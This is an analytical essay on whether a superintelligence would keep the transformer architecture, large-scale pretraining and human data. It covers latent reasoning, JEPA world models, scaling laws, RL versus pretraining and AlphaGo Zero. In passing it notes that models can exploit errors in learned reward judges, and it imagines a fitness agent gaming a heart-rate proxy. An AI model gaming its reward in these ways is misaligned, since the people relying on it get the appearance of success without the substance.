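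### Reasoning without words

Written reasoning carries little information per token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token holds at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal vector the model uses to choose it contains thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model takes that vector as its next input instead of choosing a token, and produces text only when it answers.

Hao and colleagues tried latent reasoning on GPT-2, a small, old model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). On a logic test that requires searching through many branching paths, latent reasoning scored 97% and written reasoning 77.5%. This is probably because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. On school arithmetic, latent reasoning did worse, scoring 34% against 43%. Geiping and colleagues (2025)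 trained a related model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The Tiny Recursive Model from the ARC tests works in a similar way.

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so it isn't known whether the gains would hold in larger models. Developers also have a reason to avoid these designs, since they would lose a readable record of the model's reasoning.

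### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun wants to change what the network predicts. In a podcast quoted by ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, calls the term "overloaded" and uses it for models that learn the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface.

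LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. For video, training goes roughly as follows:

1. Software hides part of a clip. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y.
2. An encoder network E turns x into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A second encoder Ē, a slowly updated copy of the first, produces a representation of y.
4. A predictor network P receives E(x), along with the location z of the hidden part, and guesses the representation of y.
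5. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the distance ‖P(E(x), z) − Ē(y)‖.

The network never has to draw the missing pixels. If the clip shows a car passing a tree, a model that predicts pixels loses accuracy for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, even though nobody could have predicted where the leaves would be. A JEPA encoder can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the car. But an encoder could also give every clip the same representation, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. Engineers use the slowly updated copy, which the gradient doesn't reach, to prevent this.

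To control a robot, engineers train a predictor that also takes the robot's next action as an input. The system uses it to simulate sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal image. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. Meta said in 2025 that it had trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It said the robot succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up and place such objects.

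The AAAI report (2025) contends that an agent can't learn how to act just by watching video. V-JEPA 2 did need some experience of acting, but very little compared with the amount of video it had watched. Its tasks were short, though, and according to Transformer, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific jobs.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models, with a reported seed round of $1 billion. That much money means the idea will get a serious trial, but the funding is not evidence that the idea works. The best-known robot result comes from Meta, and Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for large models that simulate the world, so existing laboratories could adopt world models if they turn out to matter.

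LeCun rejects next-token prediction as the route to human-level AI, but a superintelligence built his way could still be a pretrained transformer. V-JEPA 2, which follows his approach, is built from transformers.

### What experts expect

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI includes both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers. Only 19% of all respondents worked at companies. Respondents could also choose which themes to answer, and just 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of a self-selected group rather than of all 475 respondents.

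The survey accompanied the work of 24 researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder, the researchers found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past episodes.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" in 2026 that the present approach, including reinforcement learning, written reasoning, retrieval and tools, is insufficient for AGI. They don't support this claim with a poll. They say the approach lacks nearly unlimited context, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive environments, and they treat all three as evolutions of the present paradigm.

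The objection about planning has become weaker. Genewein and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that moved a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Scores in the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply during 2026.

However, people can usually check quickly whether software works, which isn't true of the results of most jobs. None of these feats required a model to get better at its job over a year of doing it, as a new employee does. The consensus is therefore most convincing about continual learning. Even if the consensus is right, the first superintelligence could still resemble today's language models, since most of what these researchers want to add would be built on top of a transformer.

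### The Rush–Frankle wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, have a public bet on whether transformers will still lead on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on that date. Frankle bet for it and Rush against.

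Rush already expected to lose when he discussed the bet on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He had reviewed five years of work on transformers and concluded that nothing important in their core had changed. He said that companies avoid major changes because very large training runs need years of planning, and that hardware built around the transformer makes it even harder to displace. He took his side because he was optimistic that someone in a small laboratory would find something radically new.

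Traders on the play-money site Manifold put Frankle's chance of winning at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Nineteen Metaculus forecasters gave 98% in November 2025 on a very similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). Much of this gap probably comes from the wording. Rush told a Manifold trader that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers, but in 2022 he had not decided how to treat diffusion models, which generate their output by removing noise step by step. Another trader asked about hybrids. With less than three months left, Frankle looks very likely to win unless he and Rush decide that hybrids count against him. They may also have trouble settling the bet, because the companies with the best closed models disclose little about their designs.

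A different market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, stood at 51% in February 2026. Under its rules, a model is a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. A hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer is therefore a transformer, but it could count as something else if the matrix A in the equation above were changed so that the memory of the linear layers fades. A better question for forecasters is whether the system will contain any full attention. Current hybrids suggest that it will, since even designs meant to reduce the use of full attention keep some of it for exact recall.

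### Could AI systems design a different successor?

Rush's reasons for expecting little change are about human laboratories, but AI systems could make exploration much easier, and they already help to improve algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and has a language model propose changes to promising ones. Software runs and scores each new version, and the good ones join the collection for the next round. Genewein and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with faster methods for multiplying matrices and with improvements to chip circuits that went into production. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries had cut the training time of Gemini, the company's main family of models, by 1%.

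Others have applied automated search to architecture. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu and colleagues describe a system that ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 linear-attention designs that they say beat human-made ones. People had chosen to limit the search to linear attention, and the test models were small. Nvidia developed Jet-Nemotron (2025) by starting with a trained transformer and searching for the layers where full attention was worth keeping. Both searches produced designs similar to existing ones. A search of this kind has to score every candidate quickly, so it easily misses ideas that help only in a very large network.

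AI labs now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully had needed human intervention.

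If this work were speeding up the whole field, AI capabilities should be improving faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

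This evidence covers only a few months, and research done in August may not show up in a released model until the following year. The case for acceleration rests mainly on the quantity of AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, so AI labour would dominate research soon after it caught up. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI will probably speed up research, but point out that even very fast digital researchers have to wait for the results of large experiments. A new architecture needs such experiments, because nobody can be confident that it works at scale until someone has trained a large version.

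### The first superintelligence and those after it

The first superintelligence will probably be built by a laboratory that is in a hurry and owns chips suited to transformers, which favours an architecture like today's. The past decade's progress also favours continuity. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which Genewein and colleagues attribute largely to many small, accumulated changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The case for continuity could weaken a little if existing models can be converted cheaply. *Priming* describes making hybrids from trained transformers, which lets a laboratory change part of the architecture without paying for a complete new training run.

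We can reasonably assume for now that the first superintelligence will have some full-attention layers, many layers that need less compute, and some form of lasting memory. It is much harder to predict whether that memory will be in its parameters or in its notes. The system may also reason in vectors, but there is little public evidence for this.

Later systems might look less like today's language models, because a superintelligence could run far more design experiments than people can and might understand networks well enough to predict how an untested one would behave. But it wouldn't necessarily need a new design to make progress, since later systems could improve through the data and tools that earlier ones produce.

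Even a modest chance of redesign adds up over several generations. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superintelligence has an 80% chance of keeping the transformer's core, and that each successor that inherits the core has a 70% chance of keeping it. The chance that the third successor still has the core is then 0.8 × 0.7³, or about 27%.

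## Will large-scale pretraining remain central?

Whether pretraining remains "central" depends on what the word means. It could mean that pretraining uses the largest share of the training compute, that it supplies most of the finished system's abilities, or that it is a first step that nothing can replace. A laboratory could spend 30% of its compute on pretraining and 70% on reinforcement learning (RL), and still find that the RL achieves nothing without the pretraining.

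Pretraining is probably losing its place as the largest use of compute in the strongest models, and researchers disagree about how much of those models' ability comes from it. But every general-purpose system so far has started with pretraining, so the first superintelligence will probably need it too.

### The scaling law and its corrections

A power law in total compute doesn't separate the effect of a larger network from the effect of more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

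L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

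From more than 400 training runs, they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Ten times more data divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times more data would reduce the last term to 0.086 and the loss to about 1.86. That is only 4% lower, because the other two terms don't change.

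Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper changed how laboratories spent their compute. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had implied that most of any increase in compute should go into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

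The constants themselves have proved less reliable. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. They estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, ten times as much data divides the data term by 2.3, a larger factor than with the 2022 constants, but for Chinchilla that term is only 0.075 to begin with. The gain from the extra data is therefore a little over half of what the 2022 constants imply.

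Both sets of constants describe networks that use all their parameters for every token, so it isn't obvious what N should be for a model divided into experts. DeepSeek's larger V4 model had about 21 training tokens per parameter if all its parameters count, and about 670 if only the active ones do. The formula also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It is still useful for seeing why returns diminish, but forecasters can't expect the 2022 numbers to give a good prediction for a model built today.

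### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the most widely used estimate of the usable stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already allows for repetition, since developers can train on the same text about four times before the benefit falls much. The paper projected that developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032. Its first version, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, so these dates can move a lot when the assumptions change.

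A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If developers split each increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the number of tokens doubles every year. Starting from the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4, a developer would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years. The stock would last less than two years on the low estimate and about five on the high one. Developers who put more of their compute into later stages of training would take longer to use it up.

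Running out of text may matter less than people think. By the corrected constants, a model already trained on 33 trillion tokens could lower its loss by only another 0.024 with unlimited text of the same kind. By the 2022 constants, the figure is 0.067. Neither figure is very reliable, because the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens. Average loss also gives little weight to rare subjects, where more text might help most. Still, if the corrected law is even roughly right, a developer near the limit needs different data much more than additional web pages.

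Images, audio and video would add to the supply of training data, but Genewein and colleagues note that people may not produce these fast enough either, which leaves machine-generated data as the remaining option.

### What synthetic data can add

Training a model on its own unfiltered output works badly. If a fact appears once in every 10,000 passages and the model generates 5,000, the fact may well be missing from the next model's training data, and later models can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeating this process degrades models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding generated text to the human text, instead of replacing the human text as the earlier experiments had, can avoid the damage.

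Synthetic data becomes much more useful when something selects the good examples. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 3 of 100 attempts and a program can check the answers. The developer keeps the three correct solutions and trains the next model on them. These examples are better than the model's usual output because of the checker and the computation used on the 97 failures. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searched for better moves than its network first suggested and then trained the network on the results. They also expect useful data from the billions of interactions between people and AI systems.

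Many subjects have no such checker. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks can have several good outcomes, so developers use learned reward models or other language models as judges. These judges only approximate what people want, and models can learn to exploit their mistakes during training. Synthetic data can therefore improve models greatly in mathematics and programming, but its value for subjects such as history or management is much less certain.

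Developers already use a lot of synthetic data in pretraining. Nvidia's public dataset Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, mostly rewritten web text. If that share rose from 30% to 90%, the training method would be the same but the data would no longer be mostly human-made. Anyone forecasting that "pretraining will remain central" should specify whether this would count.

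### Which stage uses the most compute

DeepSeek's figures show how small the later stages of training were until recently. The company put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and the cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, mostly by RL, at about $294,000, or roughly 5% as much. For V3.2, in December 2025, it reported that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. xAI had already reported a larger share in July 2025, when it said that it had run RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale".

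Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year. OpenAI had not published figures for either. Epoch thought this was because extra post-training on a smaller model had become the quickest way to improve results, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, the best model need not come from the largest pretraining run, though larger runs may still help.

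Genewein and colleagues write that by 2026, mid-training and post-training had "started to match and overtake" pretraining as the most compute-intensive parts of the process, but they don't give figures. The claim is plausible even though pretraining uses far more tokens, because RL requires the model to generate many attempts at each problem and then learn from them. In one set of small experiments, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, counted the compute for one RL problem with six attempts as equal to that for 20,480 tokens of ordinary training.

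One complication is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that usually has the same objective as pretraining, next-token prediction, but uses a narrower and more carefully chosen set of data. If a developer spends 40% of its compute on pretraining, 20% on mid-training and 40% on RL, next-token prediction still takes up most of the compute even though pretraining alone no longer does.

RL's share of training costs also can't keep growing as it did in 2025. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by 43% if RL starts at 5% of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two start out equal. Once the two costs are equal, RL spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, unless the developer cuts pretraining.

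### Sutskever's claim and the laboratories' replies

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computers keep improving but data is limited, because "we have but one internet", and he compared its contents to a fossil fuel. He expected agents, synthetic data and more computation at test time to take over as sources of progress. In later remarks quoted by the publication Transformer, he dated the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 and described the next period as an age of research "just with big computers".

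Sutskever claimed that developers can't keep improving models mainly by scaling up the same kind of training on the same stock of text. People sometimes take him to mean that larger models have stopped getting better, which is a broader claim. His claim could be true even if every new model still begins with pretraining. Transformer's own assessment is that scaling still works and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.

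Some laboratories have reported large gains from new pretraining since then. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the company had seen, with "no walls in sight". A month later, DeepSeek reported that V3.2 had narrower knowledge of the world because it was trained with less compute, and announced plans for more pretraining. It followed through in 2026 with V4, which used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, based on the rule that compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens.

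These statements call for some caution. Google was promoting a product, and better pretraining can mean cleaner data or a better architecture with no increase in scale. DeepSeek was catching up with larger competitors, so its gains aren't good evidence about returns at the frontier. But companies were still paying for larger pretraining runs when they could have spent the money on RL, which is stronger evidence than an announcement.

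### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

If RL only makes a model use what it already learned in pretraining, then pretraining is the main source of capability, even if it takes little compute. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this premise by comparing models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers.

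Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. In practice, researchers don't know p. They generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

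A model can improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@256. For example, a pretrained model that solves each of two test problems in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If, after RL, it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition-style mathematics problems:

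| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150 of reinforcement learning (RL), most of the further gain in pass@1, the rate of solving a problem on a single attempt, came on the training problems. On a set of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL version solved one that the pretrained model didn't, but failed to solve four that the pretrained model did.

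Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution to five of the six such AIME problems that they could judge clearly. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

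Their explanation is that in RL the model learns only from its own attempts, and pretraining determines which attempts are likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of one in 10,000, only about 0.08% of groups contain a success.

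Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its own pretrained version at every k. Distillation is therefore a good way to transfer abilities from stronger models to weaker ones, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to distill from.

Other research also finds that models have a lot of reasoning ability before RL. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a suitable short opening to the answer improved a pretrained model's accuracy by more than the extra length could explain. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and distillation produce many new attention components for reasoning, while RL activates far fewer.

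Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly with one answer per attempt and a few hundred RL steps. They left open whether much more RL would change the result, and suggested that training agents over many turns might. Frontier laboratories now do both, so it is uncertain whether the 2025 results apply to their models.

### The reply from longer training

Nvidia researchers tried the first of these in *ProRL* (2025). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they penalised it for moving far from an earlier copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

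The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, as in some logic puzzles. In parts of mathematics where the starting model was already good, pass@k at high k improved little or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

This is good evidence against a general rule that RL can't extend what a model can solve, but it doesn't settle where the new abilities came from. The starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and nobody outside the companies involved knows exactly what was in the original pretraining data. Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that the starting model couldn't solve a problem. After 1,024 failures, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%.

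### Experiments that control the pretraining

Researchers who pretrain a model themselves know what data it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo. A problem's difficulty depended on how many arithmetic operations it required. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL at different levels of difficulty.

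On problems like those in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on harder problems. RL on problems that were far too easy or far too hard did not produce the same gains. This largely reconciles the earlier results, because standard mathematics and programming tests cover material common in pretraining data, while some of ProRL's puzzles were probably not common in that data.

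They also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, using only its simplest problems. RL could carry the model's skills over to that setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or zero. In a third experiment, they divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, and the combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little RL worked best for problems just beyond the pretraining range, and more RL worked better for problems further beyond it.

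*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examines what a model learns during RL. The model had to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Pretraining included only single replacements. On the harder problems, the model didn't have room to write out every replacement, so it needed valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

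The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems at those difficulty levels within 16 attempts, and its shortcuts were mostly valid. A model did not develop the same shortcuts during RL if replacements were just as common in its pretraining data but seldom followed one another in chains.

They repeated the test on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, after teaching it the individual steps. At four levels of increasing difficulty, RL enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of these even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

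These shortcuts are new procedures. But the length limit made the problems hard, and the model could already carry out each step. With more room to write, it might have solved many of them slowly without RL. The experiment is better evidence that RL can produce efficient methods than that it can lead a model to conclusions it couldn't have reached before.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before RL begins: how often the model already produces complete solutions, and whether it can perform each skill the task requires. If the model has all the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, RL mostly makes success more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never combines them, RL may teach the combination. If it lacks some skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some had every skill but learned nothing from RL because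 they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

All the controlled studies use small models or artificial tasks, and a frontier model's pretraining covers so much that it is hard to find a problem whose component skills are absent from it. The studies do agree that RL builds on skills the model learned in earlier training.

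### Can anyone assign the credit?

The percentage of a model's ability that comes from pretraining has no single value when the training stages depend on each other. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of new problems on the first try after pretraining alone and 28.3% after both pretraining and RL. With RL but no pretraining, it would have solved about 0%. Removing RL therefore lowers the score by 18 percentage points and removing pretraining lowers it by about 28, so the two losses add up to more than the full score.

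The answer also depends on what counts as an ability. If solving a problem once in 256 attempts is enough, pretraining supplied nearly all the abilities seen in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. But someone using an AI system to design a bridge won't be satisfied with one good design and 255 bad ones, particularly if nobody can tell which one is good. For that person, RL supplied much of the ability that matters.

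Forecasters can avoid most of this by asking what would happen if developers held one stage fixed. If pretraining stayed at its 2026 level, RL could probably keep improving models at tasks that programs can check, because the models would still have many skills to combine. It would help less in subjects where the model lacks basic knowledge, as the result with 0.1% of the data suggests. DeepSeek's decision to fill knowledge gaps with more pretraining fits this view.

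### Is it a first step that nothing can replace?

A system that works in language needs some kind of first step before RL. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would produce a given ten-token answer with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵¹, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. Yue and colleagues make the same point by comparing language with Go. A Go program can start from random play because it has far fewer moves to choose from and every game has a result.

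It is less clear how much pretraining a model needs first. Qu describes experiments in which Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL to partly pretrained models and found that reasoning improved substantially, even early in pretraining. Together with the finding that 1% of the data was enough to introduce a new setting, this suggests that a developer could use less pretraining than is usual now, though the model's abilities would be somewhat less broad. No one has shown this for a model near the frontier.

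It is unclear whether a superintelligence could learn without any human data, for instance in simulated worlds. To build the first superintelligence that way, a laboratory would have to replace a method that works and is already paid for with one that has never produced a general system.

Later systems might not need a pretraining run of their own. A developer could train a new network on its predecessor's outputs, perhaps without ever showing it the human text used to pretrain the predecessor. But the predecessor would have acquired much of its knowledge from that text, so the new system would still depend indirectly on large-scale pretraining.

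## Could a superintelligence learn without a large stock of human data?

The human brain shows that general intelligence doesn't require trillions of words. Researchers who study small language models often assume that a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek pretrained its larger V4 model on roughly 300,000 times as many tokens. Nobody has yet built a general learner that needs far less human data than such models. Artificial systems have become superhuman without human examples only in games and other tightly defined problems.

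"Without human data" can mean several things. A system might use no human examples but train in an environment that people programmed, or with rewards based on a rule that people chose. It might also start from a network already trained on much of the internet, in which case the phrase describes only the last stage of its training.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's engineers first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict human experts' moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it through games against versions of itself. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, started with the rules of Go but no human games, and at first played at random.

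AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, a search program explores 1,600 continuations, using p and v as a guide, and produces better move probabilities π.
2. The program chooses a move using π and plays on until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
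3. Gradient descent moves p towards π and v towards z.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss for one position is

L = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

If the network estimated v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is smallest when p matches π. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can alone, π is usually better than p. The network gradually learns to suggest the search's moves without searching, so the next search starts from a stronger network.

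After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind's paper reports 29 million games for a longer run of 40 days, far fewer than the 200 million in Sublime's account. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

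### Why Go was a special case

Go has exact rules, so a program can calculate the consequences of any move without error. Every game has a clear winner, so the reward is unambiguous. Games can also be simulated quickly, with 4.9 million played in three days, or about 19 a second. Self-play gives the program an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so it neither wins nor loses all the time.

Learning to run a small business offers none of this. No program contains the rules for how customers and competitors will react, and a firm may make a high profit this year by damaging its reputation. Gaining experience is also very slow. If one attempt took a month and a developer could run 1,000 businesses at once, 4.9 million attempts would take about 400 years.

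Driving is in between, because developers can simulate it fairly well and a crash is clearly a failure. Even so, Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving cars have driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, while the article's writer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice.

Some games are also hard to learn from scratch. The video game StarCraft II has exact rules, a clear winner and a fast simulator, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, began by imitating almost a million human games. A StarCraft player makes thousands of small decisions before the result is known, and random play almost never finds a workable strategy.

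### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, thinks that learning from experience can work beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, developers have used or will soon use most of the human data that can improve a strong agent. Human data also can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. They add that an improving agent soon outgrows a fixed procedure for making synthetic data. They conclude that agents will have to learn mainly from data they produce by acting and observing the results.

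Such an agent would learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations. It would operate software and laboratory equipment as well as talk, and it might develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought. The argument depends mostly on where the agent's rewards come from. If an expert rates a cake recipe without baking it, the agent can't discover that a recipe the expert dislikes is good, but it can if somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on real outcomes "grounded" and list many possible sources, including exam results, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

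They also suggest how people could direct these agents. For a user who wants to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward, and adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent learning. The measurements would still be imperfect substitutes for what the user wants. An agent rewarded for lowering the resting heart rate might recommend a drug that lowers it without making the user fitter.

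Silver and Sutton illustrate the limits of imitation by imagining an agent trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events in religious terms. People got past such explanations by running experiments. This is a good argument that a superintelligence will need experience, but it doesn't show that one could do without human data, because the people who ran those experiments had learned a great deal from their predecessors.

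Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, has the same limitation. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before generating a hundred million more. Formal mathematics also has exact rules and a clear test of success, as Go does. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones. They expect agents to do so now partly because language models can already operate computers, an ability that came from human data.

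### Silver's company and Sutton's laboratory

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a system with no pretraining and no human data. This goes much further than the 2025 paper, which predicted only that agents would learn mostly from experience.

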